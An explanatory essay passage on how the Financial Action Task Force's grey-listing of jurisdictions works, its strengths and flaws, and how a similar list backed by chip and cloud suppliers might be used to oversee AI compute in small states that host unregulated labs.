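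The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Officials from other countries assess each jurisdiction's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF puts jurisdictions with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they make improvements, and the worst cases on a blacklist. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those places more closely or turn them away.

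This pressure works because almost every economy needs access to international banking. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates got off the list in 2024, after two years, having tightened enforcement. But governments sometimes pass the required laws without catching many criminals, and cautious banks drop innocent customers such as charities. The pressure is also uneven. The FATF criticised the United States in 2016 for failing to record who owned its companies, but never listed it.

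A small state might host a lab with 1,000 H100s and not want to regulate it. The lab could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month while drawing about as much power as a thousand American homes. An inspection agency built to watch a few giant data centres would probably overlook it, and the host could decline to join the treaty. The FATF's method fits this case better. Governments that control the supply of chips and cloud services could agree on minimum rules, review how well each country enforces them, and require licences or extra customer checks for countries that fall short. A host that protected one lab would then risk losing computing power for all its businesses. Heim and colleagues have suggested the FATF as a model for coordinating oversight of compute.

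The United States already does something similar on its own with its new licences for chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Those licences protect American export controls, whereas a shared list would need an agreed standard for safe AI development, which does not exist. The list would also have less effect on a state that could buy Chinese chips, and governments could not use it to recall a model the lab had already published. Governments would still need inspections to limit what China and the United States train themselves, because neither country depends on the other's approval in the way a small state depends on foreign banks and chip suppliers.
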